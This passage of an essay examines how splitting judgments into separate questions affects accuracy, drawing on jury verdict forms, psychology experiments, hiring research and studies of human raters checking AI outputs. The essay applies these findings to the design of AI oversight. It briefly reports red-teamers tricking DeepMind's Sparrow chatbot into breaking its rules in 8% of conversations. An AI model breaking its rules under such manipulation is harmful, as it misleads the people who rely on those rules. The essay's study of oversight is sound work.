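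Koh also refused to search for a lawful theory that might justify the award, citing an earlier ruling that judges should not "bend over backwards" to find one. Her refusal can be reconciled with *Gallick* because the evidence was different. White was guessing at what the jurors understood by "mishap", whereas the awards matched the expert's figures so closely that Apple didn't dispute how the jury had calculated them.

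One problem with the award came from Apple's expert, who had counted sales from before Samsung received proper notice of most of the patents. The jury relied on his figures. In all, Koh set aside $450 million for 14 products, leaving $599 million, according to MTLR's *Judge cuts down Apple's damage award by 450 million dollars* (2013). A second jury awarded $290 million for those products after six days of trial, according to Elmer-DeWitt's *The verdict is in* (2013).

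In another patent trial between the companies in 2014, the jury had what Elmer-DeWitt (2014), in *Apple v. Samsung II*, called a "user-friendly checklist". Koh still had to send the jurors back because they had awarded nothing for one version of a phone. *Samsung still owes Apple $119.6M after jury reshuffles damages* reports that they returned with the same total. They may have chosen the total first and then divided it among the phones. If so, the separate figures are weak evidence of the harm each phone caused.

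### Why answers conflict

No one seems to have published a count of how often jurors' answers conflict. Reported cases are a poor substitute, because they include only conflicts that someone noticed and thought worth arguing about. Longer forms do create more opportunities for error. If jurors make an error in one answer out of 1,000, and the errors are independent, a form with 500 answers has a 39% chance of containing at least one error. The chance of a visible conflict would be lower, because not every error produces a contradiction.

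Some conflicts arise because jurors misread a question, as may have happened with "mishap or injury" in *Gallick*. Overlapping questions make such conflicts more likely. Questions 13, 16 and 20 all dealt with whether the railroad had been careful enough, so a juror who understood the issue slightly differently each time could easily contradict herself. A single question on foreseeable harm and another on reasonable care would have given her fewer chances to do so.

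Jurors can also skip questions. One member of the first Apple jury told CNET that the debate over whether earlier inventions invalidated a patent was "bogging us down", so "we skipped that one". The jury still found all seven patents valid, according to Harvard's JOLT Digest. The jurors may have returned to the question later, but the completed form can't show whether they considered it seriously.

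Compromise is harder to detect. In a mortgage fraud case that Koh discusses, the jury awarded the average, to the dollar, of the figures from the two sides' experts, although the judge had told jurors to disregard one expert's theory. Jurors who disagree about liability can make a similar bargain by finding for the plaintiff and awarding very little. Their answers may then be inconsistent because they never agreed on a single account of the facts. Majority voting can also produce contradictory answers when every juror is consistent, which is called the doctrinal paradox, but the Apple jury had to be unanimous.

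In other cases, jurors don't see what an answer implies. The Apple jurors' note suggests that they didn't know which of their answers conflicted, even after the judge told them that some did. In *Gallick*, the trial judge had told the jurors that if the railroad's negligence played any part in the injury, the railroad had a duty to anticipate that injury. The jurors found that negligence had caused the injury, so under that instruction they should have answered yes to question 20, but they answered no.

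### The Texas reform

Texas had more experience with these problems than most states. In 1922 its Supreme Court held in Fox v. Dallas Hotel that each ground needed its own question. After a car crash, a jury might have to say whether the driver was speeding, whether that was negligent and whether it caused the crash, then answer similar questions about his brakes and whether he was watching the road. Judges also asked about alternative explanations, so a jury could find both that the driver's negligence caused the crash and that the crash was an unavoidable accident, meaning one that nobody's negligence caused.

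In *Arnold v. Panhandle and Santa Fe Railway Co*, a Texas case that reached the US Supreme Court in 1957, the jury's general verdict favoured an injured worker but its answers to specific questions favoured the railway. White later cited the decision as an example of reconciling the two, but a dissenting justice thought the answers "wholly inconsistent" with the verdict. Lawyers in such a system had good reason to search a long list of answers for a contradiction that might overturn the result.

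Texas changed its rules in 1973 to let judges ask juries broad questions and to bar separate questions about alternative explanations, such as unavoidable accident. In 1988 it required broad questions "whenever feasible". The standard question in a negligence case is now whether each named person's negligence caused the event. Because the jury does not answer separate questions about speed, brakes and attention, it cannot give conflicting answers about them.

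But the court can no longer see which of these persuaded the jury. In Crown Life Insurance v. Casteel (2000), the trial judge had put thirteen possible grounds for liability into a single question, and some of them were not legally open to the plaintiff. The Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because nobody could tell whether the jury had relied on a valid ground.

Broad questions therefore prevented some reversals caused by conflicting answers but led to others caused by uninformative ones. The reform was probably still worthwhile, since many of the old questions were redundant, but it is less clear that it made verdicts more accurate. A juror could misunderstand what counts as careful driving just as badly as under the old system, and others would be less likely to notice.

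### Telling jurors what their answers will do

A jury can answer every question consistently and still produce a result it didn't intend. In Kansas, an injured person can recover damages only if less than half of the fault is theirs. Suppose jurors think a driver with $400,000 in losses was half to blame for a crash, and expect him to receive $200,000. If they put his share of the fault at 50%, he will get nothing, but at 49% he would get $204,000.

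States disagree about whether judges should tell jurors the effect of their answers. When jurors divide fault by percentage, the Minnesota Office of the Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 49. Special Verdicts and Interrogatories* directs judges to explain the effect of the percentages, unless the case is so complex or the law so unsettled that the explanation might mislead. Texas forbids judges to tell jurors directly about the effect of their answers, but they may do so incidentally as part of a proper instruction.

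Supporters of disclosure argue that jurors will guess at the consequences anyway, and that wrong guesses lead to results the jurors didn't want. Opponents reply that a special verdict is supposed to separate the facts from the outcome. If jurors know that a driver found 50% at fault recovers nothing, sympathetic ones may write 49% without changing their minds about who caused the crash.

There is little evidence to settle the dispute, because none of the defamation experiments measured whether jurors could see where their answers led.

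Complete secrecy is also difficult. Under the Kansas form in *Johnson*, jurors were to consider damages only if the injured driver's share of fault was below 50%, so an attentive juror could work out the rule. The Apple form revealed much more, labelling each answer "for Apple" or "for Samsung". The jurors still contradicted themselves, because the labels showed which side an answer helped but not which other answers it ruled out.

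This suggests a compromise for AI oversight. A form can explain how the questions depend on each other, for instance that reviewers should not rate a source's quality if they have said no source exists. It can leave out how many failed items will block a release. Reviewers would then be less likely to contradict themselves by accident, and someone who wants the release to go ahead would find it harder to adjust their answers to get it approved.

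### Conflicts as warnings

General verdicts can hide flaws in a jury's reasoning, so the absence of conflicting answers does not make them better. Jurors can misunderstand a question of law, skip an issue or strike a bargain and still return the same verdict of "liable." Sood argues that general verdicts can conceal both misunderstandings of the law and failures to apply it.

Courts often do little to uncover such mistakes. *Trade Secret Litigation* (Fish and Green, 2024), a guide for defence lawyers, describes a 2023 case in which a company claimed that a competitor had misused several trade secrets. An appeals court restored the jury's general verdict because the evidence supported at least one of the alleged secrets. It declined to decide whether the others were valid, partly because of the form of the verdict. The jury may have relied on a valid secret, or entirely on information that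 was never secret. A visible contradiction in the jury's answers would have been more useful to someone checking whether the verdict was right.

A form can even use overlapping questions as a deliberate check. Suppose a reviewer answers two yes-or-no questions that must have the same answer if the reviewer understands them, and gets each wrong 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, the answers will conflict in 18% of cases. When they agree, both will be wrong only about 1.2% of the time:

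0.1² / (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.01 / 0.82 = 0.012

Checking for inconsistent answers means someone has to look again at nearly a fifth of the cases, and it helps less if the errors share a cause. A reviewer who thinks a company's press release counts as independent evidence will make the same mistake on both questions, so the answers will look consistent. Consistent answers are therefore weak evidence of accuracy, as the Galaxy Prevail award illustrates.

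### What an overseer can do about a conflict

Sending the questions back is usually the best first step, because the person who gave the answers can explain them. It works best immediately, while the reviewer remembers the material. The request should identify the conflicting answers, as the Apple jurors needed the court to do, without hinting at which one to change. Software could do this automatically, but if a form refuses contradictory answers, reviewers may learn to change whichever one is easier. The developer should keep both the original and corrected answers so that a specialist can see what changed.

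Discarding the judgment and asking someone else makes more sense when the first reviewer seems to have misunderstood the standard. If the answers go back to that reviewer, the revised ones might be consistent but still wrong. The new reviewer should work without seeing the first answers. Using a new reviewer costs more than sending the answers back, but for most AI outputs it costs far less than a second trial.

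The developer can also let one answer prevail, which is quick and needs no further human work. The same choice arises when an AI judge's item scores contradict its overall score. Rule 49 lets specific answers override the general verdict. This is sensible if a reviewer finds that a safety claim in the solar report has no source but approves the report anyway. It could be dangerous if a reviewer passes an AI system on every item of a safety checklist but recommends against releasing it because of a problem the checklist doesn't mention. Following the specific answers would then mean releasing the system. It would be safer to let the more cautious answer stand until someone has asked the reviewer what was wrong.

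## How overall impressions affect separate answers

When all the answers on a form agree, the reviewer may have judged each point carefully, or may have formed one opinion and repeated it in every answer. Breaking a judgment into questions works best if each question is easier to answer correctly than the whole, and if the answers don't just repeat an overall impression. Psychologists have tested both conditions with jurors, job interviewers, intelligence analysts and medical examiners.

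### How jurors turn evidence into stories

In *Explanation-Based Decision Making* (1993), the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie argue that jurors decide a case by constructing a story about it. Their story model has three stages. Jurors arrange the evidence into an account of what happened, using motives and causes to connect events and their own knowledge to fill gaps. They learn from the judge what each verdict requires. Then they choose the verdict that best fits the story. At this last stage, a juror might have to decide whether a man who was "pinned against a wall" counts as "unable to escape" in a claim of self-defence.

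Interviews showed that jurors who chose different verdicts had built different stories from the same evidence but largely agreed on what each verdict meant. They may all have misunderstood the law equally, but explaining it better would not have settled their disagreement about what happened.

According to *The O.J. Simpson Stories* (Hastie and Pennington, 1996), jurors are more confident in a story if it explains most of the evidence, is coherent and has no good rival. At Simpson's murder trial, prosecutors said he had left bloodstained socks in his bedroom after the killings, while the defence said the police had planted the blood. A juror could not decide what the blood proved without deciding whether to trust the police, which depended on other evidence. Some sub-questions are therefore hard to answer well in isolation.

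But people who rely on a story can also skip parts of the law. Hastie (2008, *What's the story?*) asked 20 college students to think aloud about whether a company should pay punitive damages, which punish a defendant for especially bad conduct. Fifteen relied mainly on a narrative and only three on the legal elements. A finding of recklessness required both that the company knew of a probable danger and that its conduct fell far below ordinary care. When Hastie then asked about each element, 11 students said they had considered the first of these and six the second. Only one student had fully considered every element. Hastie suspects that asking directly led students to overstate what they had considered.

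This is a good argument for written questions, although the sample was tiny. A form would at least have made the other 14 students consider ordinary care, but it would not have guaranteed that they understood the question. In *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, Hastie and Pennington describe jurors applying a rule that a person claiming self-defence must first "exhaust all means to avoid combat". Many concluded that the defendant should never have gone to the scene of the fight, and so had lost his right to claim self-defence. They had misunderstood the law, so they would have given the wrong answer to a separate question about the rule.

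### The same evidence in a different order

Stories can also persuade people for bad reasons. In one of Pennington and Hastie's experiments, mock jurors heard a recording of 100 statements from a murder trial, 50 for each side. The researchers put each side's statements either in the order in which the events happened (story order) or in the order in which witnesses had described them. The share of jurors who voted guilty changed greatly:

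| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

All four groups had the same evidence, but their conviction rates differed by up to 47 percentage points. At least some jurors must have favoured a side because its story was easier to follow. A fluent, well-organised AI-written report could have the same advantage, whatever the quality of its evidence.

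Sorting evidence by question may make decisions less accurate. In 1992, Pennington and Hastie compared evidence presented in story order with evidence grouped by legal issue. According to *Diverging Decisions?*, jurors who received the evidence as a story were more likely to decide for the side with the stronger evidence, and were more confident. Jurors in the different conditions remembered the evidence equally well, so forgetting can't explain the difference. Those who received it by issue probably found it harder to see how the pieces fitted together.

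*Diverging Decisions?* raises the possibility that special verdict forms could harm decisions in the same way. This worry is reasonable, but the experiment divided the evidence, whereas jurors with a special verdict form still hear the whole trial and can construct a story before they answer the separate questions. The experiment is stronger evidence against giving reviewers an AI-written report in fragments sorted by topic when they need to see how its claims depend on one another.

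### How a favoured verdict changes the answers

Reading everything first creates a different problem. In *A Third View of the Black Box*, Simon (2004) argues that people's judgments of the facts shape their conclusion, which in turn changes how they judge the facts, so the verdict they choose seems better supported than it is. He calls this coherence-based reasoning.

*Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction* (Holyoak and Simon, 1999) used a fictional lawsuit to test whether overall impressions affect separate answers. A company called Quest sued an investor, Smith, who had posted a critical message about it online shortly before it went bankrupt. The two sides disputed six points, including whether the message had caused the collapse and whether the internet was more like a newspaper, which was subject to libel law, or a telephone system, which was not. Students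 rated similar arguments before they knew anything about Quest, then rated the arguments in the case after giving a verdict.

The case was close, with 26 students deciding for Quest and 22 for Smith, yet three-quarters of them rated their confidence at one of the top two levels on a five-point scale. The two groups' views of the separate arguments had also moved further apart. On a scale from −5 to 5, average support for Quest's position rose from 0.37 to 1.42 among students who decided for Quest and fell from −0.20 to −1.56 among those who decided for Smith.

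The answers also became much more closely related. Before the case, students who thought a message like Smith's could cause a collapse were slightly less likely to compare the internet to a newspaper (a correlation of −0.30), but afterwards they were considerably more likely to do so (0.53). The two questions are unrelated, but both answers helped Quest. Of the 21 correlations among the six points and the verdict, two were significantly positive beforehand and 20 afterwards.

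The formula that Kohli applied to panels of AI judges gives a rough idea of how much independent information was lost. The average correlation between answers on the six points rose from 0.06 before the case to 0.42 after the verdict. By that formula, the six early answers contained about as much information as 4.6 independent ones, and the six later answers about as much as 1.9. A six-question form may therefore provide little more information than a two-question form.

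To find out when the change happened, Holyoak and Simon asked some students to rate the arguments before giving a final verdict, while they waited for another judge's ruling. Most of the change had already happened. Holyoak and Simon concluded that it was part of making the decision, not a later attempt to justify it. But they had just asked these students which way they were leaning, so the ratings could have been an attempt to justify that leaning. The distinction matters less when designing a form, because a reviewer who has read a whole report will usually be leaning one way already.

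A small follow-up with 19 students suggests that people may not notice the change. Two weeks after their first ratings, students who had decided for Smith remembered those ratings as averaging −1.32, when the true average was −0.30. Students who had decided for Quest remembered theirs accurately, and the difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance. Still, recording a reviewer's first answers would be safer than asking for them later.

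*Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning* (Simon and Read, 2023) notes that this kind of reasoning lets people reach a clear conclusion from conflicting information, and that the conclusion is usually sound. The paper also uses this reasoning to explain the halo effect, in which a good opinion of one quality improves people's opinion of unrelated ones. It probably affects judgments most in close cases like Quest's, which the researchers designed to be ambiguous. In real trials, the evidence influences verdicts more than anything else, according to Bornstein and Greene's *Jury Decision Making*.

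### Answering while the evidence comes in

Asking for answers before the reviewer has seen everything may not avoid the problem, because people can form a favourite very early and interpret later evidence to suit it. Psychologists call this predecisional distortion. To measure it, researchers ask people after each item of evidence which side is ahead and which side that item supports. They compare these ratings with those of people who had no favourite when they saw the same item.

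Newswise's *Jurors Distort Evidence to Favor Their Tentative Verdict* (2001) reports that Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo found this distortion in students and prospective jurors. The first of their two studies involved 248 students, according to Scientific American's *Tentative Verdicts Distort Jurors' Final Decisions*. Warning people about the bias did not remove it, and people who were more confident in their tentative verdict distorted the evidence more.

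Lawyers can influence which side jurors favour. In *The Role of "Stories" in Civil Jury Judgments*, Hastie (1999) mentions an unpublished experiment in which 75% of mock jurors convicted when an opening statement introduced the prosecution's story, and 40% when it introduced the defence's. The summary at the top of an AI-written report could affect a reviewer in the same way.

Answering in steps can also give the last evidence too much influence. Qiao and Lagnado, in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, gave 159 people four items of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. Some judged the probability of guilt after every item, and others only after each set of four. Among people who judged after every item, the average final probability was 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did. Among those who judged only after each set, the order made no significant difference.

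Qiao and Lagnado also asked how likely each item would be if the defendant were guilty and if she were innocent. They used these ratings to calculate what each person should have concluded under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. People who judged every item came close to the calculated figures. Those who judged whole sets came close in one order, but in the other they put guilt at 50% when their own ratings implied 63%. So judging in steps made people more consistent with their own ratings, but their conclusions still depended on the order of the evidence. Bayes' rule gives the same result in any order if the ratings stay the same, so people probably rated some items differently depending on what they had already seen.

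Holyoak and Simon's students gave the most independent answers in any of these experiments before they knew which side each answer would help. A developer could copy this by giving each question to a different reviewer, or by hiding the overall purpose of the review. Neither method would work for a question that requires knowledge of the rest of the case, like the one about Simpson's socks.

### Job interviews and formulas

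Splitting a judgment has a much better record in hiring. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions, and the interviewer scores the answers on a fixed scale. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever seems useful and forms a general impression. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) estimates the correlation with later job performance at 0.51 for structured interviews and 0.38 for unstructured ones.

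Those figures were too high. Employers can measure performance only among the people they hire, who vary less than the full pool of applicants. This lowers the correlation, so researchers adjust it upwards. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued that earlier adjustments had often been too large. Their revised estimates were 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. Both were lower than before, but the gap between them was wider.

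*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel and colleagues, 2013) compared fixed formulas with people's overall judgments based on the same data. The formulas' predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with job performance, compared with 0.28 for the overall judgments, even though many of the judges knew the jobs and organisations well. The comparison rests on a fairly small number of studies.

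Correlations like these are easier to understand as the chance of picking the better of two random candidates. If scores and performance both follow a normal distribution, the figures are:

| Method | Correlation with performance | Chance of picking the better candidate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 56% |
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 64% |
| Overall judgment of the data | 0.28 | 59% |
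| Formula applied to the same data | 0.44 | 65% |

These are useful gains for an employer who hires hundreds of people, but even the better methods pick the wrong candidate more than a third of the time.

Formulas do well partly because, unlike people, they give the same information the same weight every time. Robyn Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that even adding up relevant scores with equal weights often predicts better than expert judgment. Outside hiring, the advantage of formulas is smaller. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000) reviewed 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate than expert judgment on average, though in many of the studies the two were about equally accurate.

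The two comparisons support different parts of the case for decomposition. The research on formulas shows that people are poor at combining information, but much of that information came from tests and records, so the research provides little evidence about whether people can answer sub-questions well. Structured interviews do require people to judge each answer, but they also use better questions and ask everyone the same ones, so scoring the answers separately may account for only some of the improvement.

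### Delaying the overall view

In the 1950s, Daniel Kahneman designed a structured interview for the Israeli army, which he describes in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). The interviewers, who were young conscripts, had been forming a general impression of each recruit, and their predictions were almost useless. Kahneman told them to ask factual questions about six traits and to score each trait before moving on to the next. They objected to being turned into robots, so he let them finish by closing their eyes and giving an overall rating.

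The sum of the six scores predicted recruits' performance much better than the old interviews had. To Kahneman's surprise, the final overall rating predicted it just as well as the sum. An overall impression can evidently be useful if the interviewer has already considered each trait separately.

Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony (2019), in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, turned this into a procedure for companies called the mediating assessments protocol. Before considering an acquisition, for example, executives list a few things to assess, such as the target's technology and finances. Analysts score each item from the evidence, keeping the scores as independent of one another as possible. The board then discusses the scores one at a time before discussing whether to buy the company. It makes the final decision by judgment rather than by applying a formula to the scores.

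The protocol fits the research on coherence well, because it collects separate answers before anyone argues for a conclusion. There is less direct evidence for it. The army interview changed the questions as well as the order of judgment, and a board considering an acquisition usually knows who wants the deal. Assigning items to different analysts is probably the most valuable part, because one person's impression then can't affect every score.

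### Estimating a number from its parts

Estimates of quantities are a clearer test because researchers can look up the right answer. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, randomly divided 151 people into two groups. One group answered questions directly, such as how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans had used in 1970. The other estimated the parts, such as the number of families and the share that owned a Polaroid camera, and the researchers combined these estimates. The combined estimates were more accurate, especially on subjects people knew little about.

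Later work found that splitting an estimate into parts does not always help. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) reanalysed 15 problems from earlier studies. Splitting helped with the nine whose answers were very large and uncertain, but not with the other six. They then collected 1,078 estimates from 280 people and found the same pattern. When the quantity was neither extreme nor very uncertain, estimating the parts often made people less accurate.

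A little mathematics explains why. If an estimate is a product of parts, its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. When the errors in the parts are independent, their variances on the log scale add:

total error² = error₁² + error₂² + error₃²

Suppose a direct estimate has a typical log error of 1.0, or a factor of about 2.7. If it is split into three parts with errors of 0.5 each, the total error is √0.75, or 0.87, which is a factor of 2.4 and better than the direct estimate. If the parts have errors of 0.6, the total is √1.08, or 1.04, which is a factor of 2.8 and slightly worse. For splitting to help with k equally uncertain parts, the error in each part has to be less than 1/√k of the error in the direct estimate. That limit is 0.58 for three parts and 0.32 for ten, so each added part has to make the others easier to estimate.

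Splitting a judgment into three parts helps less when the errors in the parts are correlated. If the errors have a correlation r, the total variance is 3 × error² × (1 + 2r). With an error of 0.5 in each part, a correlation of 0.17 is enough to remove the whole gain. For example, someone who overestimates every part by 20% will overestimate the product by 73%.

Averaging has the opposite effect. When an interviewer scores a recruit on six traits and takes the mean, independent errors partly cancel, and the error in the mean is 41% as large as the error in one score. If the errors have a correlation of 0.42, as the later answers did in the Quest case, the figure is 72%. So splitting a judgment into ratings and averaging them can help even when each rating is quite poor, while multiplying estimates requires each one to be accurate. A verdict that requires a yes to every question is more like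 the product, because one wrong no is enough to change it.

### Intelligence analysts and competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have tried to keep analysts from being swayed by the explanation they favour early on. Richards Heuer, who worked for the CIA, developed a method called analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists the possible explanations along the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation. The explanation with the least evidence against it ranks first.

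*Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) tested a structured method called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses on a task with known probabilities. Analysts who had just learned the method were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate than those of untrained analysts. A simple statistical correction worked much better. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging across analysts reduced the average error by 61%.

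Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, studied how 50 analysts worked. Those trained in Analysis of Competing Hypotheses did not follow all of its steps. The evidence that the method reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and the method may have increased inconsistency and error.

The grid probably fails partly because the answers it allows are too crude, so analysts can fill in every cell sensibly and still get a poor result. Suppose an item of evidence has an 80% chance of appearing if the first explanation is true and a 40% chance if the second is. An analyst could reasonably mark it as consistent with both, and it would then have no effect on the result. But it should double the odds in favour of the first explanation, and four independent items like it would raise even odds to 16 to 1.

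### Checklists for clinical skill

Medical schools have long had a similar debate. In a common type of exam, students see actors who play patients, and an examiner either ticks off each correct step or rates the overall performance. *OSCE Checklists Do Not Capture Increasing Levels of Expertise* (Hodges et al., 1999) compared 14 medical students, 14 trainee family doctors and 14 experienced family doctors. The experienced doctors got the highest overall ratings and the lowest checklist scores.

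The usual explanation is that experienced doctors ask fewer questions because they know which ones matter, while the checklist rewards thoroughness. But the three groups did not differ significantly in how often they reached the right diagnosis. The examiners may have recognised skill that the checklist missed, or a confident manner may have impressed them.

*A Systematic Review of Validity Evidence for Checklists Versus Global Rating Scales in Simulation-Based Assessment* (Ilgen et al., 2015) covered 45 studies and found that examiners agreed with each other about as well when using checklists as when giving overall ratings. Scores from the two methods had an average correlation of 0.76. Overall ratings were more consistent from one task to the next, which is an advantage if the aim is to measure general skill. But that consistency could also reflect a halo effect in studies where the same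 examiner rated a student more than once.

A checklist for AI outputs could produce the same error that Hodges and colleagues found. A model that solves a problem by a short, unfamiliar route may skip steps that a checklist written for ordinary solutions requires. An expert reviewer could recognise that the answer was still right, but a non-expert often could not. The better results from experts' overall ratings are therefore a poor reason to rely on a non-expert's overall impression.

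### When splitting helps, and whether it helps novices

People benefit from splitting a judgment when they know more about the parts than about the whole. Few people in 1970 could have guessed how much Polaroid film Americans used, but most had some idea how many families there were. Splitting also helps when people answer the separate questions before they have a favourite, or when different people answer each one. Combining the answers with an average or a fixed formula can work well even if they are rough, while multiplying estimates or using a grid of consistent and inconsistent marks can lead to a bad conclusion even if the answers are reasonable.

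Most of these conditions don't require expertise. The army's interviewers were conscripts, and the people in Armstrong's experiment gained most on the questions they knew least about. Grove and colleagues found that the advantage of formulas did not depend on how experienced the judges were. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner and colleagues, 2008), an earlier test of analysis of competing hypotheses, found that the method reduced confirmation bias only among people without professional experience as analysts.

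Novices may gain more than experts from structured questions, because experts already break down some of the judgment in their heads. Hastie and Pennington observed four trial judges working through two cases they had used with mock jurors. The judges knew what each verdict required, so they looked for evidence on those points from the start, and they paid more attention than jurors did to whether witnesses were credible. Four judges are too few to establish a general difference, but a written list of questions could plausibly give novices some of that focus.

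Novices usually lack the knowledge to write the list of questions or to answer the hardest ones. Kahneman chose the six traits for the conscripts, and the researchers chose the parts of the Polaroid problem. A lay reader who can't judge the solar energy report's explanation of how the cells work will probably answer a question about it from a general impression of the report.

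## Human overseers who answer sub-questions about AI outputs

No published study seems to have run a clean test of the proposal. Such a test would show people who know little about a subject the same AI output and the same evidence. A random half would give an overall verdict, and the other half would answer a list of sub-questions. Researchers would compare both groups' verdicts with an answer key written by experts. Several studies have come close, but in each, either something else changed along with the questions or an AI model answered most of them.

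### Judging an argument one step at a time

The most direct experiment, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020), tested whether people could check a claim about a text they had not read, with each person judging one small part of an argument. Ought, a non-profit research lab, used film reviews by Roger Ebert, so participants judged claims about human writing, not AI output.

An expert on Ought's staff read a review and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using subclaims and short quotations to support each one. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Some participants saw the main claim with its subclaims and judged how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotations and judged how likely the subclaim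 was. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

For comparison, participants also judged main claims with no evidence at all, or with a few quotations and no subclaims:

| What participants judged | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Main claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
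| Argument split into steps | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These results overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the rule for combining people's judgments after seeing the data. For the split arguments, the rule took almost the lowest probability anyone had given each step, and rejected the argument if that fell below 23%. With three other rules, accuracy ranged from 55% to 67%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim.

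The first row of the table is also a poor baseline, since people who see no evidence can only guess. A single judgment on a claim with quotations is much closer to a holistic verdict, and splitting the argument improved on that by only four percentage points. With about 50 claims in each row, chance could easily produce a gap that small, and some of the people judging split arguments had more text to read. Nobody gave a verdict after reading the whole review or the whole argument, so the experiment can't show whether splitting works better than reading either one in full.

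Ought was more informative about why the method failed. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", which sounds like teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature adults. Evidence of their real age was scattered through the review, so the second expert could not fit it into a short quotation. Anyone who read the whole review would probably have noticed that the characters were adults.

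Participants also had trouble noticing missing evidence. In another example, four subclaims about a film's politics and its ban in China seemed to support a claim about what pleased the reviewer, but none established it. Ought examined nine false claims that participants had accepted under one of the combining rules, and found that participants had overlooked missing evidence in eight. A reader judging whether the solar energy report's sources supported its conclusion would have the same trouble.

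Requiring every step to pass also led to true claims being rejected. Under an intermediate rule, Ought accepted only half of the true claims. The split arguments averaged 4.2 steps, so we would expect this rate if participants accepted each sound step about 85% of the time and erred independently. Some true claims also depended on the overall effect of a long passage, which no short quotation could convey.

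### Rating by rule, clause or error

Other early work divided up the rating of AI outputs but let raters see the whole output. In 2022 Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind published *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, which introduced a chatbot called Sparrow and 23 rules for it to follow, such as not making threatening statements. Paid participants tried to trick Sparrow into breaking one particular rule, then said whether it had. They succeeded in 8% of conversations.

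The main purpose was to train the chatbot, and separate judgments on each rule let the developers see what had gone wrong. But Sparrow counted as breaking a rule only if raters said it had. The 8% therefore measures how often raters saw a violation, and would be too low if they missed subtle ones. Asking about one rule at a time may well have made raters more accurate, but the published result doesn't establish that.

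*LongEval* (Krishna et al., 2023) had annotators judge whether AI-written summaries of stories and biomedical papers were faithful to the originals, rating either whole summaries or small units such as clauses. The standard deviation between annotators' scores was 18.5 points for whole summaries and 6.8 for small units. Scores based on only half the units ranked the summaries in much the same order as scores based on all of them, so annotators could save a lot of work by judging fewer units.

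This gain in agreement is weak evidence of a gain in accuracy. A score that averages many small marks will vary less than a single overall score even if the marks are worthless. If annotators marked each of 25 clauses by tossing a coin, their scores would have a standard deviation of 10 points, well below 18.5.

In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag and colleagues asked professional translators to mark each error in a translation and classify its type and severity. The professionals clearly preferred human translations to machine ones, whereas crowd workers who gave overall scores had ranked some machine translations above human ones. Professionals who gave overall scores came closer to the error-by-error results than crowd workers did, so expertise seems to explain at least part of the difference. Because the study treated the professionals' error marking as the standard, it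 could not test whether that method was more accurate than their overall scores.

A later method combines the two. For *Error Span Annotation* (2024), Kocmi and colleagues had annotators highlight errors, mark each as minor or major, and then give an overall score, much as Kahneman's army interviewers scored six traits before giving an overall rating. Kocmi and colleagues found that this matched the quality of the full classification at lower cost and without needing specialists in that classification. But the annotators still had to understand both languages, which a non-expert overseer of a translation may not.

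### Splitting a claim into facts

*Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) has the design closest to a clean test. In the study, 233 people checked factual claims against documents, with advice from an AI system. Some checked each claim in one step, while others first worked through the facts it contained. For example, to confirm a claim about the General Agreement on Trade in Services, participants had to check that the agreement was a treaty, that it extended the trading system to services, and that every member of the World Trade Organization had joined it.

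Splitting the claims did not improve accuracy overall, but it did help when the AI's advice was misleading, apparently because people who had checked the separate facts were more willing to reject the advice. These people also relied less on the AI in general, and He and colleagues warn that this can lead them to reject good advice if they don't think carefully enough about each step.

Whether sub-questions are worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose they make people 10 percentage points more accurate when the AI's advice is wrong and 5 points less accurate when it is right. They then improve overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. Overseers can't use sub-questions only when the advice is wrong, because the purpose of their review is to find out when that is.

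He and colleagues also tried to make people take the steps more seriously by asking them to consider how useful each document was. This made the results worse, and participants' reports of mental effort suggest that the extra questions overloaded them. Long checklists for AI outputs could have the same problem, especially if each item requires reading a separate source.

The AI's advice complicates the comparison, because the sub-questions might have helped people more or less without it. Still, this is one of the few experiments in which people had to work through the separate facts themselves, and the sub-questions produced no overall gain.

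### Subtasks written by an AI model

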